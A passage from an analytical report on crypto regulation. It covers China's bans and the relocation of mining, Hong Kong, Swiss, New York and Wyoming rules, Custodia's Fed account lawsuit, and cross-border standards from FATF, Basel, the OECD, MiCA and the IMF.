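Many of the machines went to the United States and Kazakhstan. American hashrate rose from 16 EH/s in January 2021 to 26 in June, then to 43 in August and 71 the following January. It was already growing before the Chinese shutdown, but it grew much faster afterwards. This meets the test for arbitrage, since machines left one country after a rule changed and hashrate rose in others. Some of the August increase, however, may have come from miners still in China who hid their location.

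Not all of the growth was relocation. In *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund used customs records to track exports of mining machines from China and Hong Kong. They found that the prices of crypto and of the machines were the main causes of import surges, while cheap electricity and cool weather helped determine which countries received the machines. Bitcoin was booming in 2021, so American miners would have bought many new machines even without a Chinese ban. The method can't measure mining in China, because it counts machines leaving the country.

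Bitcoin's design also helps to undo a national ban. The network pays out a fixed number of new coins roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are competing, and makes its puzzle easier when machines drop out. If half the world's machines shut down, each remaining machine soon earns about twice as many coins for the same electricity. A ban in one country raises profits everywhere else, which attracts new machines and pays for moving old ones.

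Kazakhstan borders China and had cheap power, and by August 2021 it had 18 percent of world hashrate. Then its grid began to fail. The government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones, and in January 2022 it shut down the internet during mass protests. Fortune (2022) reported that about 12 percent of the world's hashrate went offline within hours. By June 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries after years of electricity rationing and compulsory coin sales, according to a later update by Philpot. The government has since signed a decree offering miners tax exemptions.

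Other host countries have also become less willing to accept miners. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in mid-2025 because its grid was short of capacity, and Norway turned against new sites the same year. The United States has been a steadier host, with mines clustered in states such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. The Cambridge researchers suggest cheap power, available sites and favourable state laws as possible reasons.

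Russia's record is harder to interpret. Its share appeared to fall from 11 percent to 5 between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge researchers found this surprising and tentatively attributed it to political risk. Some of the fall may also have come from a change in the sample, because ViaBTC, one of the four pools in it, stopped supplying data after November. TheEnergyMag describes ViaBTC as "Russia-heavy", at least by 2025. Hashrate Index now ranks Russia second, with 17 percent.

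### Hong Kong as a lawful outlet

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own legal system and financial regulators, and it licenses crypto businesses that the mainland prohibits. Since June 2023, crypto trading platforms that serve Hong Kong investors have needed a licence from the Securities and Futures Commission. A law on stablecoins took effect in August 2025. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's equivalent of a central bank, was preparing its first stablecoin licences in February 2026, according to Whale Alert's *China expands virtual-currency ban* (2026).

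Hong Kong kept letting its platforms do more as Beijing tightened its ban. The city's Securities and Futures Commission lists three circulars dated 11 February 2026, five days after Notice No. 42. One set out a framework for perpetual contracts, which let traders bet on a token's price with no expiry date, and another allowed platforms to use affiliated firms as market makers.

Beijing limits who can use the Hong Kong outlet. A Hong Kong platform may not seek out mainland customers, and Liao and colleagues report that licensed firms have persistent trouble deciding who counts as one. Notice No. 42 treats Hong Kong as offshore, so a mainland company needs Beijing's approval before a subsidiary can issue a token there, whatever licence the subsidiary holds. A yuan stablecoin also needs Beijing's approval.

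A mainland saver therefore gains very little from Hong Kong's regime. It is more useful to local and foreign investors, and to mainland companies that want to raise money from them against approved assets. Liao and colleagues describe the city as a "regulatory testing ground" that lets China take part in the industry while limiting its exposure to the risks. That seems right, and it means the ban and the licences can coexist for a long time.

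### Did the bans fail?

One argument that the bans failed is that China was again the world's third-largest bitcoin mining location four years after it banned mining. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that miners in Xinjiang were using power that the region could not send elsewhere. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022. Local officials seem to have tolerated discreet, remote mines until operators began boasting about them on social media, according to TheEnergyMag.

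Weak local enforcement explains the mining revival better than a change of policy in Beijing. One executive told Reuters that the revival suggested regional economic interests were making policy more flexible, but inspections in Xinjiang followed within weeks, and Notice No. 42 kept the mining ban.

China's share of world hashrate still fell substantially, from half to between 12 and 14 percent. The environmental benefit is more doubtful. Moving mines abroad removed their emissions from China's total, but the Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban worsened bitcoin's worldwide footprint.

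Defenders of the bans say the main purpose was to keep crypto out of the banks and stop money leaving the country, but the 2021 notice gives at least as much prominence to fraud, illegal fundraising, gambling and losses to savers. Still, a Chinese regulator has most to lose in banking and capital flows, and the bans had quite different results in these two areas.

The bans have probably kept Chinese banks out of crypto. The 2021 notice forbids banks to open accounts for crypto businesses, settle their transactions or accept tokens as collateral, and the state can easily inspect banks because they are large and licensed. The benefit is uncertain, because India's central bank could not name any bank that had lost money by serving an exchange. But Silvergate, a Californian bank that depended on deposits from crypto companies, wound itself down in March 2023 after customers withdrew billions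 of dollars. Chinese banks avoided that risk because they had no such deposits.

Capital flows are much harder to control. China limits how much foreign currency its residents can buy, but someone can pay a neighbour in yuan for stablecoins and sell them abroad for dollars. To the bank, the payment looks like an ordinary transfer between two people. Mining can also move money out of the country, because miners pay for electricity in yuan and receive coins they can sell for dollars anywhere. Komaromi and colleagues find suggestive evidence across countries that mining can undermine capital controls in this way, so hidden mines in Xinjiang may also be weakening China's currency rules.

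In the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*, from November 2025, officials credited the crackdown with "notable results" but acknowledged that speculation had resurged, and warned that stablecoins could be used to move money illegally across the border. The bans have probably reduced this flow, because moving a large fortune this way is slower and riskier without licensed exchanges or bank accounts. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money still leaves the country.

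## Local laws that attracted or repelled business in Switzerland, Wyoming and New York

Several places have written crypto laws partly to attract firms driven out by other governments. Switzerland created licences for small financial companies and for token exchanges. Wyoming created a new type of bank for crypto companies. New York, already a financial centre, instead introduced a licence in 2015 that was so demanding that some exchanges stopped serving its residents.

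### The Swiss fintech licence

Until 2019 a Swiss company that took deposits from the public generally needed a full banking licence and at least 10 million francs of capital. The fintech licence, which parliament approved in 2018, cut the minimum capital to 300,000 francs or 3 percent of deposits, whichever was greater. The holder could take up to 100 million francs in deposits but could not lend them out or pay interest on them. This suited a payment app or a crypto broker that needed to hold customers' francs between trades.

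The cap was a problem for payment companies because a company that can't lend has to live mostly on fees and so needs many customers, yet it reaches the cap once 100,000 of them keep 1,000 francs each. *FinIA Reform* (Raijmakers, 2025) reports that firms questioned the cap and complained about slow approvals. By October 2025 only four institutions held the licence, after FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had revoked another firm's. Sygnum and SEBA, which wanted to be crypto banks, had taken full banking licences in 2019 instead.

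### Tokens in Swiss property law

A second Swiss law, on distributed ledgers such as blockchains, took effect in two stages in February and August 2021. It amended existing statutes rather than creating a separate crypto code.

Swiss law had generally required a signed document to transfer a share that existed only as a record, so a token representing the share could change hands on a blockchain while the share legally stayed with the seller. One change in the 2021 law lets a company tie a share to its token, so whoever receives the token also receives the share.

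The law also lets customers take back their tokens ahead of other creditors when the company holding them goes bankrupt. The company must have undertaken to keep the tokens available to the customer at all times, and its records must show which tokens, or what share of a pool, belong to her. Francs deposited under the fintech licence had no such protection, so customers would have had to claim them alongside the other creditors. FINMA raised this weakness in a 2022 government review.

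The law also created a licence for trading venues that deal in tokenized securities. A traditional Swiss stock exchange admits only financial firms as members and leaves settlement to a separate institution. Under the new licence, one company can run the trading, settle the trades, hold the tokens and admit ordinary individuals directly. FINMA granted the first of these licences to BX Digital in March 2025, nearly four years after they became available.

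So the law did not bring in many licensed exchanges. It also cannot explain most of the Swiss crypto industry, which predates it. CV VC, an investor in the canton of Zug that benefits if the sector looks healthy, counted about 960 blockchain companies with about 5,200 employees in Switzerland and Liechtenstein at the end of 2020. Low taxes, approachable officials and a flexible law on foundations probably did more to attract these companies, although some may have come because they expected the new law.

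Those figures average between five and six jobs per company, and many of the entities are foundations that hold a project's money while its programmers live elsewhere. The foundation behind Ethereum, the network whose token is ether, registered in Zug in 2014, but much of the programming was soon happening in Berlin and other cities. A registration is also easy to undo. Facebook and its partners set up an association in Geneva in 2019 to run a stablecoin, later called Diem, and applied to FINMA for a licence. In May 2021 they withdrew the application and moved the main operations to the United States.

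### The proposal to replace the fintech licence

The government's 2022 review concluded that the Swiss rules needed adjusting. Nearly three years later, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council moves forward with stablecoins and crypto* (2025) proposed replacing the fintech licence with two new ones. (The Federal Council is the Swiss cabinet.)

The first would be for "payment instrument institutions". They could accept any amount of customers' money and issue stablecoins, but would have to keep that money separate from their own so that customers could recover it if the institution went bankrupt. The second, for "crypto-institutions", would cover companies that hold tokens for customers, trade on their behalf or run a trading venue.

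The proposal would mean more regulation for many firms. According to PwC's *The Federal Council’s proposal for a new regulation*, much of what a crypto-institution would do currently requires only registration with a self-regulatory body that checks for money laundering. Licensed firms would need enough capital and could not offer margin accounts, which let customers trade with borrowed money. Firms that don't need a licence today would have a year to apply for one and could keep operating while FINMA decided.

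The consultation closed on 6 February 2026. SIF, the finance ministry's secretariat for international finance, had planned to send a bill to parliament in the second half of 2026 at the earliest. At the end of October 2026, Inside IT's *Bankiervereinigung fordert günstigen Rahmen für Schweizer Stablecoin* (2026) reported that the bill was not expected until 2027. The Swiss Bankers Association objects that a bank would have to set up a subsidiary to issue a stablecoin, and wants issuers to be allowed to back stablecoins with a wider range of assets. It also wants Swiss money-laundering rules brought into line with those abroad. Since 2024 FINMA has allowed stablecoin transfers only between fully identified people, and other jurisdictions are much less strict.

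Inside IT also reports that many observers now think Switzerland is behind the European Union and the United States on stablecoins. A German company, AllUnity, issues one of the few stablecoins tied to the Swiss franc, with about 35 million francs in circulation. Hofstetter (2026), in *Der Schweizer Blockchain-Standort braucht weniger Lamento und mehr Geschäft*, partly blames business, arguing that Switzerland has the rules, infrastructure and trust it needs but too seldom turns them into companies that can grow internationally. His claim about the rules is hard to reconcile with the stablecoin case, where banks are waiting for rules. Staub (2026), in *Can the Federal Council's Proposals Reinvigorate the Swiss FinTech and Crypto Sector*, points out that the government has known about substantial gaps since 2022.

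If the 2022 review counts as a call for legislation, Switzerland has met the three-year test for paralysis since December 2025. "Paralysis" seems a harsh label for a country that has published a draft and whose older laws still apply, but passing one statute early did not help Switzerland pass the next one quickly.

### New York's licence and Wyoming's charters

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, introduced the BitLicense in June 2015. A company generally needs one to hold, transfer or exchange crypto for New York residents, wherever it is based. The application fee was $5,000, but Bitstamp, a European exchange, estimated the full cost of applying at about $100,000.

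About ten companies stopped serving New Yorkers that August, when the transition period ended. Hardly any of them moved, though people called it an exodus. Kraken, a large exchange based in San Francisco, stayed there and closed its service to New York customers. That doesn't count as regulatory arbitrage, although some New Yorkers may have shifted their trading to the exchanges that remained.

Bigger companies mostly decided that New York was worth the trouble, but the department was slow to approve firms. By January 2017 it had granted only three BitLicenses, to Circle, Ripple and Coinbase, and had chartered two other crypto firms as trust companies, which also allowed them to operate in the state. By mid-2020 it had approved about two dozen firms, counting both licenses and charters.

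Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people, so it tried to attract companies with new legal forms rather than access to a large market. In 2019 the state created the special purpose depository institution, a bank for companies that other banks were reluctant to serve. According to Custodia Bank's *Appendix* (2026), which reprints the rulings in a lawsuit over one such bank, these banks can take dollar deposits, make payments and hold crypto for customers. They can't make loans, and they must back every dollar of deposits with cash or similarly liquid assets. Custodia planned to earn money from transaction fees.

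The state approved the first two of these banks in the autumn of 2020. One belonged to Kraken and the other was Custodia, founded that year by Caitlin Long, who had worked on Wall Street. Only a handful have followed.

In 2021 Wyoming created a type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are online groups that pool money and vote on how to use it, with software carrying out some of the decisions. If a DAO isn't registered anywhere, an American court may treat it as an ordinary partnership, which can make each member personally liable for its debts. Registering as a Wyoming company limits that liability. The company needs an agent in the state to receive legal papers, but it doesn't need members, an office or employees there.

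| Law | Whom it covers | What it offers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York BitLicense (2015) | Firms serving New Yorkers, wherever they are | Legal access to New York customers | Capital, cybersecurity, customer checks, and approval for major new products |
| Wyoming bank charter (2019) | Firms that choose to apply | A bank that can hold both dollars and tokens | No lending; deposits fully backed by liquid assets |
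| Wyoming DAO company (2021) | Online groups that choose to register | Limited liability for members | An agent in Wyoming; federal law still applies |

The last condition soon affected American CryptoFed, the first DAO that Wyoming recognised. It tried to register two tokens with the SEC, and in November 2021 the agency moved to block the registration, alleging that the filing was misleading and incomplete.

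A count of Wyoming's DAO companies would therefore be a very poor measure of jobs. Kraken's presence is somewhat more substantial, since its bank is based in Cheyenne, the state capital, and in 2025 the exchange said it had moved its own headquarters there. But Kraken's staff mostly work remotely, so the headquarters may bring few people to the state.

### How jurisdictions compete

A government can start regulatory competition by offering rules that some companies prefer, even if no company has threatened to leave. It gains fees, taxes or jobs if those companies register or move there.

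The classic American case is Delaware, where most large public companies are incorporated although few have their offices there. Other states let a Delaware company do business within their borders and let Delaware law govern its internal affairs. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had led a race to the bottom by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers have a reason to choose good rules, because investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad ones.

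Winter's reply depends on the people at risk noticing the rules and being able to act on them. Professional investors often can, but a customer of a crypto exchange usually can't tell how well the exchange protects her tokens, and a bank on the other side of the country has no say in whom Wyoming charters.

Competition also depends on what triggers a rule. New York's rule applies when the customer lives in New York, so a company that moves to Wyoming must still follow it unless it gives up those customers. A Wyoming bank charter, like a Delaware incorporation, can be used in other states, but only to the extent that others accept it, and for a bank the Federal Reserve's acceptance matters most.

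### Custodia's lawsuit

Banks in the United States settle many of their payments through accounts, called master accounts, at the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. A bank without one has to send payments through a private network or through another bank, which charges for the service and can end it.

Custodia applied to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in October 2020. The form was one page long, and the Fed said it usually processed applications in five to seven business days. In January 2021 the Kansas City Fed confirmed that Custodia was legally eligible and said there were "no showstoppers". Custodia also applied to join the Federal Reserve System, which would have put it under federal supervision.

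Then the process slowed and got stricter. In August 2022 the Fed's Board of Governors published guidelines that sort applicants into three tiers. Banks with neither federal deposit insurance nor a federal supervisor, such as Custodia, went into the third tier and generally faced the strictest review. That November FTX, a large crypto exchange in the Bahamas, collapsed after its managers misused customers' money. In January 2023, twenty-seven months after Custodia applied for the account, the Kansas City Fed refused it because it thought a bank so focused on crypto was too risky. The Board rejected Custodia's membership application the same day.

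Custodia had already sued in June 2022 over the delay, and now argued that the Fed had no right to refuse it an account. The case depended on the words "may" and "shall" in two statutes. A 1913 statute provides that a Reserve Bank "may receive" deposits from banks. A 1980 statute sets principles for pricing the Fed's services, one of which is that the services "shall be available to nonmember depository institutions", which include state banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve. Custodia reasoned that a bank can't use the services without an account, so every eligible bank must be entitled to one.

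A district judge ruled against Custodia in March 2024, and an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in October 2025. Judge Ebel wrote for the majority that Congress was unlikely to have used a list of pricing principles to abolish a discretion the Reserve Banks had held since 1913. He also cited a 2022 law that requires the Board to publish which applications the Reserve Banks have rejected. The law lists only types of institution that are eligible for accounts, so Congress seemed to assume that the Reserve Banks could reject eligible institutions.

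Judge Tymkovich dissented. He thought the 1980 text was plain, and that opening the services to state banks as a group means little if a Reserve Bank can reject them one at a time. He was also troubled that nobody seemed able to review a refusal. When the judges asked the Kansas City Fed's lawyer how a rejected bank could challenge the decision in court, the lawyer had no answer. In a later dissent, Tymkovich wrote that the ruling gives the Reserve Banks "a veto over states' chartering power".

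The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in March 2026, by seven votes to three, according to The Block's *Blockchain Association backs Custodia's Supreme Court bid over Fed master account access* (2026). Custodia petitioned the Supreme Court in July. The justices denied the petition on 16 November 2026, according to the docket for U.S. Supreme Court's *Custodia Bank, Inc., Petitioner v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors, et al* (2026). That ended Custodia's appeal without a Supreme Court ruling on what the statutes mean. The appeals court's reading binds federal courts in Wyoming and five nearby states.

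### Kraken's account

Kraken's bank and Custodia had the same type of Wyoming charter, the same Reserve Bank and the same third-tier status, and they applied for accounts in the same month. The Kansas City Fed (2026) approved an account for Kraken's bank on 4 March 2026, nine days before the appeals court ruled against Custodia for the last time.

The account is restricted and has an initial term of one year. The Kansas City Fed's *Supplemental Information Regarding Kraken Financial Account* (2026) explains that the bank can use only Fedwire, the Fed's service for large transfers. The bank can't borrow from the Fed, even for a few hours, it earns no interest, and its end-of-day balance is capped. Kraken's exchange has no access. These terms closely match a limited "payment account" that the Board of Governors was considering for such firms, and the Kansas City Fed suggested that Kraken's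 account could serve as a pilot.

No change in the Wyoming charter explains the different result. The firms differ, so the Kansas City Fed may have found Kraken less risky, but the Fed's attitude had also changed. In 2023 it refused Custodia outright, and by 2026 it was designing an account that a bank like Custodia could have. Custodia's lawsuit claimed a right to full access, and a loss doesn't stop a Reserve Bank from offering more limited access.

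Kraken's Fed master account still wasn't running in July, its chief executive said, according to PYMNTS's *Kraken Cracked the Fed’s Vault. It Still Can’t Spend* (2026). The wider policy is also unsettled. American Banker's *Kraken first crypto bank to get Fed master account* reports that a bank lobby group objected to the approval because the Board had not finished its rules. Board governor Christopher Waller expected the Board to finish the payment account by the end of 2026. By mid-September, a 120-day deadline in the Fed's review of payment access had passed without published conclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026).

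### Local experiments and exported risk

The case for letting states and small countries write their own rules dates to 1932, when Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Some crypto laws have worked this way. Nebraska created its own charter for crypto banks in 2021. California's licensing law, which took effect in July 2026, gives some holders of a New York licence a faster route to a California one. The country's most populous state was therefore building on New York's rules eleven years after the supposed exodus from New York.

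New York's law also seems to have protected some residents. FTX's American exchange never served the state, and neither did Voyager, a crypto lender that went bankrupt in 2022. But Gemini, which held a New York trust charter, offered a lending programme through a partner that stopped repaying customers in November 2022. About 340,000 people could not get back roughly $900 million of assets until 2024.

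Losses at Silvergate, the Californian bank that wound itself down in 2023, give some indirect support to Wyoming's ban on lending. Silvergate had put much of its crypto customers' money into longer-term bonds and lost heavily when a run forced it to sell them quickly. A bank that holds cash and short-term assets against every deposit is much less exposed to that kind of run.

Opponents argue that a state can collect the benefits of a lax charter while everyone else carries the risk. The district judge in Custodia's case warned that if every state-chartered bank could demand a Fed account, states would compete to offer the easiest charter, and their laws would be the only protection for the national payment system. The American Bankers Association made a similar argument on appeal, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account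 lawsuit* (2026). The association's members would face new competitors if more firms had accounts. *Community banks push back on Fed's 'skinny' account proposal* (Volkova, 2026) reports that more than two dozen community banks told the Fed its limited accounts could put them at a competitive disadvantage.

Tymkovich replied that the Fed has other ways to control risk. As far as he knew, the Reserve Banks had issued master accounts since 1998 and first refused one in 2015, which suggested to him that they had coped with risky banks for years. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because applications from banks with unusual charters became common only later. There is little direct evidence about Wyoming's banks, and because Custodia never got an account, nobody knows how it would have behaved with one.

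The Bahamas provides the best evidence that a local law can expose people in other countries to risk. It passed a law for crypto exchanges in 2020, and FTX moved its headquarters there from Hong Kong the following year, along with executives and staff. When FTX failed, it owed about $8 billion to customers, nearly all of whom lived abroad. They had no vote in the Bahamas, and most probably didn't know that its regulator was supposed to be supervising the exchange.

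A firm with a Bahamian licence could serve customers abroad without another regulator's approval, except in places such as New York that required their own licence. A bank with a Wyoming charter, by contrast, needed the Fed's approval to access the payment system. This contrast makes the Fed's control over access easier to defend than its handling of Custodia. An account with no borrowing and a capped balance would have limited the danger in 2020 as well as it does now, and granting one then would have given the Fed several years of evidence by the time Kraken got one.

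## How some crypto rules became common across borders

A Bahamian licence would have been much less useful to FTX if its customers' own governments had all enforced the same rules on exchanges. Governments have been working on common rules for crypto since 2018, with some success. They have used five routes, which differ most in what a country or company loses by not taking part.

| Route | Who sets the rule | What a holdout loses |
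|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering standard | Financial Action Task Force | Easy dealings with foreign banks, if the Task Force lists the country as weak |
| Bank capital standard | Basel Committee | Very little |
| Tax reporting | OECD | Data on what its own residents trade abroad |
| EU regulation | EU governments and the European Parliament | Members can't opt out; an outside company loses 27 markets |
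| Loan conditions | International Monetary Fund, by negotiation | The loan |

Holzinger and Knill list five causes of convergence. Two are imposition and legal harmonisation, and the other three are softer. No one can order a country to comply, so the pressure has to come from other governments, foreign banks and tax authorities.

### Names that travel with the money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its network, including regional sister bodies, covers 205 jurisdictions. The FATF extended its fifteenth recommendation to crypto in October 2018 and adopted the details in June 2019. Under this standard, a country has to assess how criminals might use crypto, license or register the exchanges located there, and supervise them. It can instead ban exchanges, provided it finds and punishes those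 that ignore the ban.

The best-known duty is the travel rule, which FATF carried over from bank transfers. Suppose a woman in Paris sends €5,000 of ether from her exchange to a man's account at an exchange in Seoul. The blockchain records only two addresses and an amount, so the French exchange has to send both people's names and account details to the Korean one over a separate, secure channel. If the receiving exchange is in a country without a travel rule, it may have no system for handling the names and little reason to build one. The rule therefore becomes more useful to each country as others adopt it.

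Officials from other countries grade each country's laws and practice for FATF, which publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. FATF can't fine a government, but foreign banks tend to check payments from a listed country more closely, which hurts importers and exporters who have never used crypto. FATF put Türkiye on the list in 2021. Two years later the country's finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, said crypto was the last technical standard it had to meet. Parliament passed its law on exchanges in June 2024, and FATF took Türkiye off the list the same month. The threat of listing is probably weaker for a country whose only fault is crypto, because FATF looks at all forty of its recommendations together, but even that weaker threat has no equivalent for AI.

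By April 2026, assessors had graded 149 jurisdictions on the crypto recommendation, according to FATF (2026). One was fully compliant and 51 were largely compliant, together just over a third of the total. Another 64 were partially compliant and 33 were not compliant.

The travel rule has spread faster. In FATF's surveys, 35 jurisdictions had passed a law for it by 2023 and 91 by 2026. FATF puts the latest share at 83 percent, up from 73 percent a year earlier, but it counts only jurisdictions that answered the question, and fewer answered this time. The number with a law rose only from 85 to 91 over that year, and those 91 make up 44 percent of the whole FATF network.

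The figures on bans can mislead in the same way. The share of countries that prohibit some or all crypto business rose from 20 to 23 percent in a year, but the number of such countries stayed at 33. Total bans rose from 17 to 21, while partial bans fell. FATF's standard covers how to keep criminals out of the crypto business but lets each government decide whether to allow that business, so countries that license exchanges and countries that outlaw them can both comply.

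### A capital rule that the largest members didn't adopt

Bank supervisors also wrote a global crypto standard, with less success. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on minimum standards for banks, finished it in December 2022. The standard covers bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

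The Basel Committee's (2024) standard puts tokenized shares and bonds in one group, along with stablecoins that pass a series of tests, and everything else, including bitcoin, in another. Banks must keep checking which group a token belongs to, because the capital they need depends on the group.

To calculate that capital, a bank multiplies the value of its holding by a risk weight and by the minimum capital ratio of 8 percent. The risk weight for most tokens in the second group is 1,250 percent, so a bank with $10 million of bitcoin needs $10 million of capital ($10 million × 12.5 × 0.08). For an ordinary company loan of the same size, with a risk weight of 100 percent, it needs $800,000. A bank must also keep its total holdings in the second group below 2 percent of its core capital, and normally below 1 percent.

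Markets Media's *Basel Committee Defers Crypto Standard* (2024) reports that the committee's overseers moved the standard's start date to January 2026. Hong Kong applied the standard on that date, and the European Union already had an interim version in force. Singapore had postponed its version for at least another year. Britain had not adopted the standard, and neither had the United States, although FedFin's *Bank Crypto Safety-and-Soundness Standards* reported when the standard came out that American agencies planned to implement it quickly.

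The main dispute was over stablecoins. The standard treats tokens much like bitcoin if they are on open blockchains, which anyone can help run. A bank could therefore need a full dollar of capital for a one-dollar stablecoin backed by US government debt. This became hard to defend once Congress passed a law to regulate such tokens, and in November 2025 the Basel Committee's chair, Erik Thedéen, said the committee might need a different approach. Early in 2026 the committee said it had sped up a review of parts of the standard and promised an update later in the year.

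A country that ignores the standard may get a poor public assessment, and foreign supervisors may trust its banks a little less. But its banks keep their customers and may win some from competitors that have to hold more capital. When countries as large as the United States and Britain held out, the committee reconsidered its rule before they had adopted it.

### Tax data in return for tax data

Governments have a more direct reason to join the tax framework, since it should bring them money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, wrote the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Under it, an exchange establishes where each customer is resident for tax and reports the customer's yearly purchases, sales and transfers to the tax authority in the exchange's own country. That authority forwards the figures to the customer's country of tax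 residence. The German authorities could then learn that a resident of Munich had sold €80,000 of bitcoin on an exchange in Singapore, even if she left the sale off her tax return.

The OECD delivered the framework to the G20 finance ministers in October 2022, and a year later 48 countries pledged to adopt it, according to OECD's *Secretary-General Mathias Cormann welcomes pledge by 48 countries* (2023). By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed, though OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* puts the number at 76, including 20 developing countries. The first data exchanges are due in 2027, but some countries will start later. The Philippines has committed to 2028, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines to begin automatic crypto tax data exchanges in 2028* (2026).

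A government that stays out of the exchange doesn't get the data. Switzerland, for example, will send data only to partners that formally ask for it and fully meet the OECD's standards. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Council approved a list of 57 partners, including every EU member and Britain (Faridi, 2026, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*). Switzerland will start sending data in 2028, although the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) had listed it for 2027.

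The OECD's experience with ordinary financial accounts helps. Some 116 jurisdictions already exchange data on these accounts, and in 2024 they shared information on 171 million of them, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). The OECD credits tax transparency with at least €135 billion of extra revenue, though this includes money from people who came forward voluntarily. A finance minister considering the crypto version can look at what the earlier system raised.

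The United States has been slower to adopt the framework. A White House working group recommended doing so in July 2025, according to EY's *White House recommendations could significantly affect reporting of digital asset transactions* (2025).

### One licence for 27 countries

The European Union can go further than any of these bodies because its regulations are binding law in every member state. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since June 2024 and to exchanges and other crypto companies since 30 December 2024. It sets common rules on capital, management, disclosure and the safekeeping of customers' tokens. A company licensed in one member state can serve all 27, an arrangement called passporting.

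A member state can't lawfully opt out of MiCA, but it can be slow to implement it. In December 2025 Poland's president vetoed the bill that would have given the national regulator its powers under MiCA. The regulation still applied in Poland, but no Polish authority could license Polish companies.

Outside companies can refuse to comply if they are willing to lose the market. Tether, which issues the world's largest stablecoin, chose not to apply for EU authorization. It objected, among other things, to a rule requiring the largest issuers to keep at least 60 percent of their reserves in bank deposits. By the end of March 2025, the main exchanges had stopped letting European customers trade its token.

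Member states moved to the new rules at different speeds. Companies that were already operating lawfully could continue under national rules until 1 July 2026, but each member state could shorten that period. The Netherlands allowed six months, while France and Malta allowed the full eighteen. In the second half of 2025, a Dutch exchange needed the new licence to stay open, while a French competitor could still operate at home without it. The French exchange did need the licence to use the passport in other member states.

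Passporting also means that customers across the EU depend on the least careful licensing authority. Malta had regulated crypto since 2018 and issued MiCA licences to several large exchanges within weeks of the start date. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed one of these approvals and reported in July 2025 that the Maltese regulator had enough staff and expertise but had granted the licence while important issues were unresolved.

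That September the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly, and France's regulator said it might refuse to honour another country's licence. Malta's regulator replied that central supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that ESMA take over the supervision of all crypto companies.

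Malta may have been quick because it had seven years of practice, and a review of one licence can't show that its standards are generally low. But Malta has much the same incentive to be lenient as Wyoming has with its bank charters.

### El Salvador's loan

El Salvador's bitcoin law took effect in September 2021. It required businesses to accept bitcoin if they had the technology to do so, and the government gave $30 in bitcoin to people who signed up for its payment app, Chivo. A few months later the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, urged El Salvador to reverse the policy.

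The government held out for almost three years. In December 2024 it reached a preliminary agreement with the IMF on a $1.4 billion loan that required it to let businesses refuse bitcoin. The government also agreed to collect taxes only in dollars, limit its own dealings in bitcoin and gradually withdraw from Chivo. The legislature changed the law on 29 January 2025, and the IMF's board approved the loan four weeks later. Salvadoran businesses no longer have to accept bitcoin, though lawyers can argue over whether it is still legal tender in name.

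The timing makes it very likely that the loan caused the change, but the government gave up little because most Salvadorans had never made a habit of paying with bitcoin. The government also kept announcing new bitcoin purchases after the deal. In July 2025 the IMF said that the official reserve had grown because the government was moving coins between its own wallets rather than buying more.

IMF loan conditions influence one borrower at a time, and only while that country needs the money. Argentina promised to discourage the use of crypto as part of a $44 billion IMF programme in 2022, but the IMF has no such leverage over Switzerland or China. El Salvador's concessions to the IMF also covered only payments and public money, and the country still licenses crypto companies and competes for them.

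### Washington changes course

None of the five routes explains what the United States did. It joined the trend towards licensing stablecoin issuers through a reversal at home.

Under Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, the agency regulated crypto mainly by suing companies. In June 2023 it sued Binance and Coinbase, the largest American exchange, arguing that many tokens they listed were unregistered securities. Its 2022 accounting guidance also made it expensive for banks to hold tokens for customers.

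Within days of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, the SEC set up a crypto task force and withdrew the accounting guidance. It dropped the Coinbase case in February and the Binance case in May. The SEC could move this fast because none of these steps required a vote in Congress.

Congress did pass a law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It is the first federal law on them and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. They must publish the contents of the reserve every month and follow anti-money-laundering rules, and they can't pay interest to holders. If an issuer fails, holders have first claim on the reserve. From July 2028, American exchanges generally won't be able to offer a dollar stablecoin unless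 its issuer has a licence under the act or comes from a foreign country whose rules the Treasury considers comparable.

Congress allows an issuer that isn't part of an insured bank to stay under a state regulator if it has no more than $10 billion of tokens outstanding and the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The Treasury writes the principles for judging similarity. The state certifies that its rules meet them and must recertify every year. A committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer reviews the initial certification.

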